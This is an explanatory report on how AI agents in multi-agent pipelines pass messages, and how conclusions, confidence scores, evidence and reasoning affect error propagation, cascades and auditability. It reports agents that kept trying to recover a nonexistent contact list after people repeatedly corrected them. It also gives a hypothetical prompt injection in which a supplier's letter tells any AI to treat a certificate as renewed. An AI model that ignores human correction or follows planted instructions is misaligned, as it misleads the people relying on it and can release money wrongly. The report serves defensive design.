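# Message Formats for Communication Between AI Agents and Their Effects on Safety

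## How agents hand work to each other, and what a message can contain

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and can use tools or take actions, such as searching a database, opening a file or making a payment. Software around the model turns its output into actions and returns the results as new input. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes this as a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the outcome and plans again. A chatbot that answers a single prompt has no such loop, so it is not an agent under the study's definition.

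Several agents can also work on one task. Reid and colleagues define a multi-agent system as two or more agents that can affect what each other does or knows. The agents may be linked by a written message, a call from one program to another, or a folder that they both read from and write to. Policy documents use the term "agentic AI" for a similar arrangement. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* applies it to co-ordinated agents that break a task down and delegate its parts.

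A pipeline is a chain of agents in which each works on what earlier ones produced. A handoff is the point at which one agent's output becomes another's input. The sender is the agent that writes the message, and the receiver is the agent that acts on it. Some software documentation uses "handoff" more narrowly. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs*, for instance, uses the word only when a specialist agent takes over the conversation, and has a separate name for when a managing agent calls a specialist as a tool and keeps control of the reply. The broader definition covers both, since in both cases one agent acts on text that another wrote.

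### What the receiver gets to see

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) describes a common pipeline of four agents: a researcher collects figures, an analyst calculates with them, a writer turns the results into prose and a reviewer approves the text. Each agent receives only the previous agent's text. It does not receive the source documents, any indication of how sure the previous agent was, or a record of where content came from and which agents or tools changed it (its provenance).

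Designers have practical reasons for this narrow view. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and every word costs money to process. If an agent forwards a long chain of reasoning, every later agent that shares the conversation has to read it again. Huang, Wu and Zhang (2026) point out in *What Should Agents Say?* that the processing costs compound from turn to turn, and that the text can fill the window before the task is finished. The AI company Anthropic presents the narrow view as a benefit in the documentation for its agent toolkit. A main agent can start a subagent, which normally begins with a fresh context and learns about the task from text the main agent writes for it. The subagent may then go through dozens of files, but the main agent receives only its final message, not the files or the results of its tool calls. To check whether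 the subagent read a file correctly, the main agent would have to open the file itself.

Other toolkits start from the opposite default. OpenAI's *Handoffs* describes software in which the new agent sees the entire previous conversation unless the developer installs a filter, such as one that removes all tool calls. Inspect, the testing software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also lets developers choose how much the receiving agent sees. UK AISI's *Multi Agent* describes a built-in filter that passes on only an agent's last message.

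There is little evidence about which setting is more common in practice. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups about practice in mid-2026. In the customer-facing systems they heard about, one agent typically routes a query to a specialist and passes on the full original context, sometimes with a structured form attached. They see little room for miscommunication in such short relays. Singh and Pawar discuss longer chains in which each agent reworks the previous one's text, so the two accounts are compatible. The risk that a receiving agent gets too little information seems to arise mainly in those longer chains and when subagents report back in summary.

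Longer chains are still uncommon, at least by design. Reid and colleagues found that organisations have many agents but rarely connect them deliberately. The main exception is coding tools, which start worker agents to handle subtasks in parallel. Use is growing from this low level. SiliconANGLE's *Databricks reports finds surge in AI agent adoption despite governance bottlenecks* (2026) reports that multi-agent workflows among customers of the data company Databricks grew by 327% over four months, though only 19% of the organisations had deployed agents at scale. These figures cover one vendor's customers, and the growth rate doesn't show how many workflows there were at the start. The OECD's *Putting agentic AI systems to work* (September 2026) draws on interviews with practitioners in 25 organisations across 11 countries. None gave its agents unrestricted autonomy, and many required a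 person's approval at fixed points.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model takes in all its input as one sequence of text, which can include the developer's instructions, the user's request, the contents of a file and messages from other agents. Markers separate these parts, and developers train models to give some parts more authority than others. But this training only creates a tendency, and the usual design doesn't enforce it, so a model may follow a sentence in the data as if it were an instruction. An attacker can exploit this by placing instructions in material the model will read, which is called prompt injection.

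An honest message can also affect what its receiver does. If a sender adds "already checked, no further action needed", the receiver may skip a check it would otherwise have made.

According to Anthropic's documentation, recent versions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, scan a subagent's final message for text that resembles instructions from the surrounding software before the main agent reads it. If a line imitates the marker that opens a user's turn, the scan inserts a character that breaks the imitation. For some other patterns, it adds a warning at the top of the message. The scan never deletes or rewords what the subagent wrote, so an ordinary sentence that misleads the main agent still reaches it unchanged.

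Even when a message is divided into labelled fields, the receiving model reads it as text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, gives a sample message format with separate fields for the sender, the receiver, the time and the type of message, which must be one of eight (a request, a proposal, a report of failure and so on). The sample also includes a function that converts the record into a few lines of text for the receiving agent's prompt. The fields are useful for security because software can check them before that conversion.

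### Content and form

That sample format also shows how easily two design choices can be confused: how a message is structured and what it should say. The format limits the message type to one of eight values, but the sender can write anything in the content field, from a bare verdict to ten pages of reasoning.

Content is the information that a message carries. At minimum, this is a conclusion, meaning the answer, verdict or chosen action without the grounds for it. The sender can add a confidence score, which is a number or grade for how likely it thinks the conclusion is to be right. It can add evidence that lets the receiver check the claim, meaning source material, tool output or a pointer to either. It can also add its reasoning, a term used for both reasoning traces and rationales. A reasoning trace is the text that the model produced while working towards the answer, whereas a rationale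 is an explanation that it wrote for the receiver after reaching its conclusion.

A message's form is how the sender writes down the information. The sender can write free text or fill in a schema, a fixed specification of the message's fields and the values each may take. A schema with only a verdict field is as strict in form as one that also has fields for a file name, a page and an expiry date, but only the second gives the receiver something to check. A sender can also quote its evidence in free text.

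Huang and colleagues observe that designers have paid less attention to what messages contain than to how agents divide roles and in what order they take turns, and most systems leave the message as unconstrained natural language. The researchers list five common practices: forwarding everything, including the reasoning; having the model write more briefly; sending only the conclusion; sending a short summary; and sending only the work product, such as a plan or a critique. Briefer output and summaries control the message's length but leave its content to the sender.

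In *What Do Agents Communicate?*, Chun and Ahmed (2026) sorted the messages in 41,330 conversations between agents that were solving mathematics, coding and general knowledge problems and had not been told what to send. In the two designs where agents respond one after another, more than nine in ten responses contained reasoning. Explicit checks of that reasoning were much rarer, appearing in at most 1.2% of responses in one design and in 16% to 26% in the other. None of the study's five categories covers source documents, and the agents had no tools for fetching them. The results therefore show that agents readily volunteer reasoning, but not how often they would pass on evidence if they had any.

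### The supplier's certificate

An invented example makes the four kinds of content easier to compare. A company pays a supplier only if the supplier holds a valid safety certificate on the day of payment. Three agents work in a pipeline. A research agent, the only one that opens the supplier's documents, reads them and sends a message to an analyst agent. The analyst agent judges from that message whether the supplier holds a valid certificate. If its answer is yes, a payment agent releases the money.

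The payment falls due on 4 May 2026. The supplier has sent two files. One is the safety certificate, which expired on 31 March 2026. The other, dated 16 March, is an application to the certifying body for a renewal. The body has not yet decided on it, so the supplier has no valid certificate and the company should not pay. The research agent, however, mistakes the application for a renewal. Its message to the analyst could take any of these four versions, all in free text:

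| Content | The research agent's message |
|---|---|
| Conclusion only | "The supplier's safety certificate is valid." |
| Conclusion and confidence score | "The supplier's safety certificate is valid. Confidence: 95%." |
| Conclusion and evidence | "The supplier's safety certificate is valid. Sources: certificate, page 1, 'Valid until 31 March 2026'; letter of 16 March 2026, page 1, 'Application for renewal of safety certificate'." |
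| Conclusion and reasoning | "The certificate runs to 31 March 2026, so I need to see whether the supplier renewed it. There is a renewal dated 16 March, before the expiry date. Cover therefore continued without a gap. The supplier's safety certificate is valid." |

Every version contains the same wrong conclusion, but the analyst's chance of noticing the error varies. The conclusion alone gives the analyst no sign of it. The score correctly indicates that the research agent has few doubts, but this doesn't help the analyst find the error. The quoted evidence includes the word "application" and a date that has passed, so an attentive analyst could work out that the claim does not hold. The reasoning shows that the conclusion depends entirely on a renewal, so the analyst might ask to see it. However, the misreading itself ("There is a renewal") is stated as plain fact.

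Each version could also be written as a schema. The first would become a single field for the certificate's status that permits the values "valid", "expired" and "missing". The research agent would enter "valid", and the software would accept it because it is a permitted value. Adding a fourth value, "renewal pending", might prompt the agent to reread the letter, though it could still choose the wrong value.

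### Three standards for judging a message

The first thing to ask about in any such design is error propagation, which is how readily one agent's mistake passes to the next and becomes the basis for further work. In the example, the research agent's "valid" becomes the analyst's "yes" and then a payment. Chun and Ahmed note that such failures often become visible only once the system has produced its final result. An error can also spread through a file rather than a message. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' summary of *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) describes a case in which one agent asked another to use a contact list that did not exist. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied that it should hold 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as evidence of a lost list and tried to recover it, although people repeatedly told them that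 the list had never existed.

The manipulation surface is everything a receiver reads that an attacker or a faulty sender can influence, weighted by what the receiver can do. In the example, the supplier wrote the letter and stands to gain from the payment. A sentence planted in that letter matters more once it reaches an agent that can move money than while it has reached only an agent that can read files.

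Auditability is people's ability to establish afterwards what happened, including which agent introduced an error and what information it had at the time. Reid and colleagues discuss part of this as attribution, which means assigning causal responsibility for an outcome to the agents and to the people or organisations behind them. This is a matter of record keeping when there is one agent, but when there are several, investigators may have to piece the chain of events together, and how well they can do so depends on the logs. Those logs contain more than messages. Anthropic's toolkit, for instance, stores each subagent's full transcript in a separate file, so an investigator may be able to read material that the main agent never saw.

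A message may do well by one of these standards and badly by another. Suppose the supplier's letter includes small print telling any AI system to treat the certificate as renewed. If the research agent forwards the whole letter, the analyst can discover that the renewal is only an application, and a later investigator can see exactly what the analyst read. But the analyst also receives the small print and may follow it. If the research agent can send only one of three permitted words, the analyst never sees the supplier's instruction. The research agent may still send "valid", perhaps because it followed the small print itself, and the analyst would then have no way to discover the error.

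## Passing conclusions only

The simplest conclusion-only message is a label, such as "valid" in the certificate example. A summary is longer ("The supplier has kept its safety certification up to date") but gives the receiver nothing more to check. A finished document, such as a two-page assessment of the supplier, may be a thousand words long and contain no quotations or page references. The sender can also pass on only a chosen action. For example, the analyst agent might tell the payment agent to release the money without mentioning the certificate.

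When a message consists only of the word "valid", any reader can tell that the grounds are missing. A fluent assessment that states only a conclusion gives a reviewer no more to check, but the reviewer may not notice because it looks like the product of careful work.

### Reasons to send so little

Short messages require less processing, and a label limits what an attacker can pass on. An instruction hidden in the supplier's letter can't get through a field that accepts only one of three words, although it may still influence which word the research agent picks. An action chosen from a fixed list gives the same protection. A summary or a finished document doesn't, because the agent writing it has read the letter and may copy the hidden instruction into the text.

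Passing only the verdict also helps protect privacy. The supplier's file might contain bank details, prices and inspectors' names, none of which the payment agent needs to act on the verdict.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) suggests one more reason, which is that a person's actions may be the most credible information about what that person knows. Someone who buys a product, for example, has staked money on it. An AI agent that reports "valid" usually has no comparable stake, so this argument is weaker for pipelines.

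### The free cross-check

These savings would come at no risk if a bare conclusion could never make the receiver's decision worse. According to Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, designers of pipelines commonly assume something close to this. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. The receiver has its own evidence about the question.
2. If the sender's conclusion is right, it may correct a receiver that would otherwise have made a mistake.
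3. If the sender's conclusion is wrong, the receiver can ignore it and rely on its own evidence.
4. The message can therefore help but not hurt, so adding more such handoffs can only make a pipeline more reliable.

The argument has a respectable basis in decision theory, in a result that the statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s. Take a decision-maker who looks at some evidence and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. Now add a message. Every rule for acting on the evidence alone is still available, since the decision-maker can follow it and disregard the message. The best rule that uses both must then do at least as well on average as the best rule that uses only the evidence:

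V(evidence and message) ≥ V(evidence)

Here V is the highest expected payoff the decision-maker can achieve with the information in brackets. By Blackwell's more general theorem, one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible decision if and only if someone could produce the second by adding random noise to the first. Throwing the message away is an extreme case of adding noise.

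The inequality holds on average. Even an ideal receiver will sometimes give up a right answer because of a wrong message, but right messages correct its wrong answers more often. The inequality also assumes that the receiver follows the best available rule for weighing a message, which includes ignoring one that deserves no weight. This assumption fails for language models, which can't always ignore a bad message even when they have the evidence to refute it.

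The argument fails sooner in the certificate example because the analyst agent never opens the supplier's documents. It has no evidence of its own, so a wrong "valid" goes undetected. Adding a reviewer to a pipeline provides no cross-check unless the reviewer can see something besides the answer under review.

### Information cascades

The claim that more handoffs can only help has a separate flaw, which would remain even if every receiver were perfectly rational. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, illustrates it with two neighbouring restaurants. Diners initially think restaurant A is very slightly more likely to be better. Each of 100 diners also has a private tip of equal quality, and 99 of the tips favour B. The one person whose tip favours A happens to choose first and goes to A. The next diner sees this, treats the two conflicting tips as cancelling out, and goes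 to A because of its small initial edge. The second diner would have chosen A with either tip, so the third learns nothing from that choice and is in the same position. All 100 end up at A, although their combined tips make it practically certain that B is better.

Bikhchandani and colleagues, who independently developed a similar model, call this an information cascade, a run of decisions in which each person copies earlier people's choices regardless of their own information.

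The model applies to a chain of agents that each have some evidence but pass on only their conclusions. Suppose a certificate is equally likely to be valid or expired. Each agent in turn examines a different piece of evidence and gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time. It sees all the earlier agents' conclusions, but not their signals, and reports whichever answer it finds more likely. If the two answers seem equally likely, it follows its own signal.

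The first agent reports its signal as its conclusion, so the second agent knows both signals. If they agree, the second agent gives the same answer as the first. If they differ, they cancel out and the second agent follows its own. Either way, the first two conclusions reveal the first two signals.

Suppose the first two agents reported "valid" and the third agent's own signal points to "expired". Each signal shifts the odds by a factor of 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. With two signals for "valid" and one against, the odds are (7/3)² × (3/7) = 7/3, which is a 70% chance that the certificate is valid. The third agent therefore reports "valid" whatever its own signal was. The fourth agent learns nothing from this report and faces the same choice, as does every agent after it.

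If the first two agents disagree, their signals cancel and the third starts afresh, so the chain can be analysed in pairs. Both members of a pair are right with probability 0.7² = 0.49 and wrong with probability 0.3² = 0.09. They disagree in the remaining 42% of cases. A cascade starts with the first pair that agrees, and the chance that it is a wrong one is

0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 15.5%.

A longer chain doesn't reduce this figure. The chain still does better than a single agent, which errs 30% of the time. But if the agents shared their signals and took a majority vote, a group of nine would err about 9.9% of the time, and a group of 99 would err less than once in ten thousand. An endless chain of agents that pass only conclusions does slightly better than a majority vote over five signals and worse than a vote over seven.

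The rule for breaking ties strongly affects how often the chain goes wrong. In the 1992 model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, an agent that finds both answers equally likely tosses a coin. The second agent's agreement is then weaker evidence, because it may have come from the coin, but the third agent still follows two matching conclusions. If each signal is right with probability p, the chance that the chain settles on the right answer is p(p + 1) / 2(1 − p + p²). At p = 0.7 the chain goes wrong about 24.7% of the time, compared with 15.5% when the second agent's report always reflects what that agent saw.

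Cascades are also easy to break, because every agent in the chain knows that the consensus may rest on just two signals. If a contrary signal becomes visible to all, the next agent whose own evidence also contradicts the consensus is back at even odds and follows that evidence. In a pipeline, quoting one line from the certificate could be enough to break the cascade.

Part of the trouble is that labels are coarse. A later survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), explains that cascades generally don't form when agents can choose from a continuous range, because each choice then shifts a little with the agent's private signal and later agents can infer the signal from it. Adding just a few options doesn't always help, though. In one of the survey's examples, agents with the same 70% signals choose a number between 0 and 1 and incur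 a penalty equal to the square of its distance from the truth. If they can choose only 0 or 1, the first agent's choice reveals its signal. If they can choose 0, ½ or 1, the first agent's estimate is either 0.7 or 0.3, and both are closest to ½. It therefore chooses ½ whatever its signal, and the next agent learns nothing from the choice. A designer who adds "unclear" to a list of permitted verdicts and penalises confident mistakes heavily could get the same result.

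Some evidence suggests that language models behave this way. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) proves that such agents fall into a cascade after a finite number of steps if they update their beliefs as the theory prescribes. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested how models actually behave in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which of them to recommend. In some populations, each of 720 agents saw how many recommendations every song had collected so far, while agents in a comparison population saw no counts.

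In all 13 models tested, seeing the counts shifted agents' recommendations away from their independent choices. When the list put popular songs first, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later success better than its independent appeal did, also in every model. In a similar earlier experiment with people, popularity drifted back towards the songs' appeal in 15 of 16 populations. The models did not consistently show this correction. More capable models herded less. GPT-5 departed from independent judgement about as far as people did, while the small model Gemma 3 4B went more than eight times as far. The comparison with people is loose, since they listened to the songs and downloaded them. Taste in music also has no right answer, so the experiment measures herding but not how often herding leads to mistakes.

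### When receivers give up correct answers

Gong and colleagues measured those mistakes directly at a single handoff, in which one model drafted an answer with its reasoning and another gave the final answer. The 750 test items came from five benchmarks. BIRD asks for database queries, DROP tests reading comprehension, and HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA require combining facts from several passages. The main sender was GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The receivers were GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5 and Qwen3.6 Plus, so the study didn't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

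For each item, the researchers kept the receiver's evidence fixed and changed only the message. The receiver saw the original message, a neutral placeholder, or a version that another model had rewritten to reach the opposite conclusion. The researchers counted an item as one the receiver could solve alone if it answered correctly in at least two of three runs without the message. This gave 2,667 cases across the five receivers.

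When the receivers saw the sender's message, they got 297 of those cases wrong, or 11.1%. Among the 25 combinations of receiver and benchmark, the error rate was highest for Kimi K2.6 writing database queries, at 32%. The researchers examined 82 of these errors individually. In 77 of them (94%), the receiver had adopted the sender's specific wrong answer rather than making a different mistake.

The 11.1% understates the effect of a wrong message, because the 2,667 cases include many in which the sender was right. On HotpotQA, the researchers separately looked at questions that the receiver could answer but the sender had got wrong. GPT-4o mini gave up its correct answer in 17 of 64 cases, DeepSeek V3.2 in 10 of 64 and Kimi K2.6 in 3 of 70. With the message hidden, the counts were 1, 1 and 0.

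Overall accuracy is a better test of whether receivers can ignore bad messages than the number of correct answers they lost, since even an ideal receiver would lose some. Averaged over the study, receivers that had their own evidence did 0.6 percentage points worse with the message than without it, a difference indistinguishable from zero. But this average combines large gains and large losses. Excluding DROP, accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount in 13 of 20 combinations, and six of those declines remained significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. GLM-5 lost 12.7 points on database queries. A receiver that could ignore the message would not have lost accuracy on average. By contrast, GPT-4o mini gained 21.8 points on 2WikiMultihopQA, where it was right only about half the time on its own and the sender was right 87% of the time.

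Tests with rewritten messages confirm that receivers respond to the conclusion. On HotpotQA questions that the sender had answered correctly, receivers scored 90.8% without a message, 96.0% with the original message, and 57.0% with a version rewritten to support a wrong answer. Rewriting also changed much of the reasoning, so the researchers tried changing only the final answer line and at most one sentence stating the conclusion. The rest of the message still supported the right answer, but on MuSiQue, GPT-4o mini switched to a wrong answer in 12 of 48 cases and DeepSeek V3.2 in 13 of 51. Both models also switched significantly often on HotpotQA, at 11% to 13%. Kimi K2.6 rarely switched, and on database queries there was only one switch across three receivers. A stated conclusion can therefore override the reasoning above it, but not for every model or task.

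Other controls rule out simpler explanations. To test whether receivers were deferring to a colleague, the researchers relabelled the message as the output of an unverified tool, or removed the label. Neither change made a detectable difference, nor did instructing receivers to give the evidence priority. To test whether a second look at the question was enough to change answers, the researchers gave receivers the same second look without a message. Far fewer correct answers changed. On database queries, GPT-4o mini lost 2 correct answers without the message and 17 with it.

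In nearly all of 60 traces where DeepSeek or Kimi followed a teammate's wrong answer, the receiver first cited relevant evidence. In one HotpotQA case, the question was which of two film directors, Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter, came from the United States. According to the passages, Wang was born in Hong Kong and Richter in Connecticut. DeepSeek V3.2 cited both facts, remarked that its teammate "oddly picks Wayne Wang", and then gave the same answer for the sake of consistency.

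These experiments don't show the effect of sending only a conclusion, because the messages also included the sender's reasoning. That reasoning sometimes helped even when the conclusion was wrong. With Kimi K2.6 as the sender on MuSiQue, messages with wrong conclusions raised accuracy by 19.1 points on the questions the receiver couldn't answer alone, often because the right answer appeared in Kimi's reasoning. They lowered accuracy by 22.8 points on the few questions the receiver could answer alone. A wrong conclusion sent without reasoning wouldn't have helped this way, which is one reason other researchers have tried removing the answer and keeping the reasoning.

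The receivers also had better evidence than most pipelines can offer. They got exactly the right passages or the full description of the database, while a deployed agent may have incomplete search results. It is unclear whether incomplete evidence would make agents rely on messages more. A better sender would not remove the problem. GPT-5.4 answered 84.5% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 50% for GPT-4o mini, so its messages displaced fewer correct answers, but they still displaced some.

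### When removing a message pays

A pipeline could have a detector that flags doubtful messages and removes them before the receiver reads them. Gong and colleagues worked out how accurate such a detector would need to be. On database queries, removing a wrong message raised the receiver's accuracy by 10.9 points, but removing a right one lowered it by 20.7. The detector's precision is the share of flagged messages that really are wrong. Removal breaks even when precision equals the loss divided by the sum of loss and gain:

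20.7 / (20.7 + 10.9) ≈ 66%.

On 2WikiMultihopQA the threshold was about 94%, because removing a wrong message gained only 1.7 points there while removing a right one cost 25.4.

The detector, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached a precision of 92% on database queries, well above the threshold, but only 35% on 2WikiMultihopQA. Few of the sender's answers on that benchmark were wrong, so even a modest number of false alarms outnumbered the correct ones. This makes filtering hardest to justify in pipelines where the sender is usually reliable. For a payment, though, the designer would not count errors equally, because paying an uncertified supplier may cost far more than delaying a legitimate payment. That would lower the precision needed to justify stopping a message.

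### Answers from several peers

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) comes closer to testing the effect of bare conclusions. A model first answered a multiple-choice question alone. It then saw answers from six simulated peers, given without reasons ("I go with (B)"), and answered again. The study used 2,500 questions and four small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

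In the baseline condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Models that had been right at first switched to a wrong answer 15.6% of the time. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, this rose to 62.9%. Unanimous right answers had a smaller effect, raising the share of initially wrong models that corrected themselves from 32.7% to 51.5%. Unanimous wrong answers also made mistakes converge, as 56.8% of initially wrong models moved to the peers' answer.

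The asymmetry in the paper's title is less certain than the overall effect. In the baseline, the right answer already had the most votes, which discouraged harmful switches and encouraged beneficial ones before any peer changed sides. When the peers were unanimous, the two rates were closer, at 62.9% and 51.5%. The researchers also note that the questions a model first got wrong were probably harder. The models differed widely. Six wrong peers misled Gemma 2 9B 18% of the time and Qwen2.5 7B 96% of the time, but Qwen was just as ready to accept a correction.

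Yielding to six peers can be reasonable. If each were right 70% of the time and they made their mistakes independently, all six would be wrong less than once in a thousand questions. Yielding is risky when the receiver sees only answers, because it can't tell whether the peers reached them independently. Six agents that all read the same faulty summary look the same to it as six that each opened the certificate.

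Prompting the models to reason step by step or to reconsider made them less likely to change their answers, but no better at telling good advice from bad. When all peers were wrong, step-by-step reasoning cut harmful switches from 63.9% to 36.5%, and the prompt to reconsider cut them to 41.2%. Both prompts also made the models less likely to accept correct answers. With the prompt to reconsider, beneficial switches when all peers were right fell from 52.7% to 33.4%.

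### Answering before reading the message

An obvious response is to have each agent reach its own answer before it sees anyone else's. Cascade theory seems to support this. Banerjee shows that a group can do better if its first few members can't see one another's choices, because their choices then reveal what they know.

Both experiments tested a version of this idea, with poor results. Qu and colleagues had every model answer alone first and kept that answer in the conversation when the peers' answers arrived. Gong and colleagues recorded the receiver's independent answer before showing it the message, and found that wrong messages still caused harm. In a separate comparison on messages the detector had flagged, answering first and then reviewing the message was no better than never seeing it.

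In Banerjee's model of the remedy, early members act on their own information and others see the result, whereas the receiver in the experiments formed an independent answer but could then overwrite it. To get the benefit of Banerjee's remedy, a pipeline has to preserve the first answer. The analyst agent could read the supplier's documents and record a verdict before it receives the research agent's message. Ordinary software could then compare the two verdicts and hold the payment if they differ, so neither agent would have to resist the other's conclusion.

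Using two agents loses some of the advantages of passing only conclusions. Both agents must read the documents, which doubles the cost and exposes a second agent to any private material or planted instructions in them. The low error rates for pooled signals also depend on agents making their mistakes independently. If both agents run on the same model, both may mistake the application of 16 March for a renewal, and the software would find two matching verdicts and release the money.

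## Adding confidence scores

A research agent could send the same bare "valid" whether it was nearly certain or was choosing between two readings it found almost equally likely. A confidence score lets the analyst agent tell these cases apart. If the message reads "valid, 0.8", the analyst can accept the verdict, look further or hold the payment, depending on how serious a mistake would be. The score is useful only if it reflects how likely the verdict is to be correct, which depends first on how the research agent produced it.

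### Three ways to obtain a score

*Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) sorts the methods into three families. The one that takes the least compute is to ask the model to write a confidence score after its answer. This works with any model, but the score is generated text like the rest of the message and can be just as wrong.

Another method calculates the score from token probabilities. A language model generates text in short pieces called tokens, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, Lin and Hooi (2025) multiply the probabilities of the n answer tokens and take the nth root, so that an answer doesn't score low just because it is long. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 give √0.72, or about 0.85. The method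 needs access to the probabilities, which not every provider offers, and the score partly measures how probable the answer's wording was compared with other wordings.

The remaining method is to run the same task several times and measure how often the answers agree. If 16 of 20 runs end in "valid", the score is 0.8. Running the task 20 times uses 20 times as much compute as a single run. The method detects unstable answers but not a mistake that the model makes every time. If the research agent mistakes the application for a renewal in all 20 runs, that wrong answer gets a score of 1.0.

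### Calibration and scoring rules

A sender is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true. Checking this requires a record of past claims whose outcomes are known, so a single message is not enough. A common measure, expected calibration error, groups those claims by stated confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size.

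A scoring rule assigns a penalty to each claim once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim was right and 0 if it was wrong. A claim made at 0.8 costs 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the sender gave to what actually happened. Suppose a sender is right about 80% of certificates of a certain kind. Its average penalty depends on the confidence it states:

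| Stated confidence | Average Brier penalty | Average logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.200 | 0.592 |
| 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.500 |
| 0.95 | 0.183 | 0.640 |
| 0.99 | 0.196 | 0.929 |

Both penalties are lowest when the sender states its true rate. Statisticians call scoring rules with this property "proper". The logarithmic rule is much harsher on near-certain claims that are wrong, because its penalty grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches 1.

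Calibration alone doesn't make a score useful. Suppose a sender judges 90 certificates and gets 72 right. If it states 80% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but a receiver can't use the scores to tell which 18 verdicts are likely to be wrong. If it instead states 95% for 60 certificates, of which it gets 57 right, and 50% for the other 30, of which it gets 15 right, it is still perfectly calibrated. The receiver can now check those 30 first, which contain 15 of the 18 errors. The Brier score, for which lower is better, falls from 0.16 to 0.115.

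### Combining two scores

A receiver with two reports will want to combine them. Suppose that valid and invalid certificates are equally common, and that two calibrated agents each report "valid" at 0.8. If they examined separate evidence and their errors are independent, the combined probability is

(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.64 / 0.68 ≈ 0.94.

In terms of odds, each report favours "valid" by 4 to 1, and the two together favour it by 16 to 1.

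Now suppose that both agents read the same letter and drew the same inference from it. The second report adds no evidence to the first, so the receiver's confidence should stay at 0.8. The formula would double-count the letter and return 0.94. With ten agents that had all read the letter, it would return more than 0.999999.

The combined score also depends on the starting odds. Suppose 90% of suppliers hold valid certificates and both agents have already taken this into account. A score of 0.8 is then lower than the receiver would have assumed without any report, so each report is evidence against the certificate, and two independent reports at 0.8 combine to 0.64.

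Elahi and colleagues measured how much the independence assumption overstates confidence, using 30 pairs of open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on five benchmarks. Both models answered a question, read each other's reasoning and answered again. The researchers then combined the models' confidence scores by multiplying the total log-odds by a factor w, which they fitted on a separate set of questions. Setting w to 1 treats the two scores as independent, while setting it to 0.5 combines two scores of 0.8 into 0.8. The fitted w was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65, which combines two scores of 0.8 into about 0.86. For one of their methods, the discount cut the expected calibration error from 0.100 to 0.055 with token probabilities and from 0.112 to 0.063 with self-reported scores.

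A fitted discount is an average over past cases, so it would be too severe for two agents that had opened different documents and too lenient for two that had read the same letter. The receiver usually cannot tell these cases apart, because a shared source is not generally observable from the reports themselves, according to a theorem in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026). The paper also cites experimental evidence that people systematically double count information from a common source.

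Extra reviewers don't reliably catch the problem. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes a test in which agents drew on a shared feed. The system accepted a rumour more than half the time, whether it took a majority vote or had a judge review the reports, even though the judge could see the original material. A receiver therefore can't safely combine scores unless each one comes with some record of the sources it is based on.

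Confidence scores can also mislead in a pipeline when each covers only one step. The research agent may be 80% sure that the certificate is valid, and the analyst 95% sure that a valid certificate is all the payment rules require. If the analyst forwards only its own 95%, the payment agent will overestimate the chance that the payment meets the rules, which is closer to 0.8 × 0.95, or 76%. Agents need to specify whether a score covers one step or everything up to that point.

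### Confidence in debates between agents

Most research on exchanging scores concerns debate, in which several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proved that under certain assumptions plain debate does not change an agent's expected chance of being right.

Their model works like an urn of coloured balls. Suppose an agent's urn holds six balls for the right answer and four for wrong ones, so the agent answers correctly 60% of the time. In each round, every agent draws an answer from its own urn and then adds one ball for each answer given, including its own. With five identical agents, three of the five answers are right on average, so each urn goes on average from 6 right balls out of 10 to 9 out of 15, which is still 60%. A single debate may drift towards the truth or away from it, but these drifts cancel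 out on average, which makes the process what mathematicians call a martingale.

The proof assumes that each agent is as likely to be right as the average agent whose answers it sees, which is true when all the agents are copies of one model and all see each other's answers. It also assumes that agents count answers without judging the arguments for them. Debate could do better if agents recognised good arguments, so the experiments matter as much as the proof. Choi and colleagues ran five agents on seven benchmarks. Qwen2.5 7B averaged 72.1% alone, 76.9% with a majority vote before any debate, and 73.8% in the best of nine debate set-ups. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 62.0% alone, 72.4% with voting and 69.9% with debate. Much of Qwen's shortfall in debate came from arithmetic, where voting scored 99%. Voting and debate scored nearly the same with a larger model, and debate among agents with assigned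 professions did slightly better than voting on medical questions.

The researchers also tried freezing every agent as soon as it gave the right answer, which raised Qwen's average after five rounds to 82.9%. Deployed systems can't do this because the right answer isn't available in advance, but a confidence score that tracked correctness could have a similar but weaker effect.

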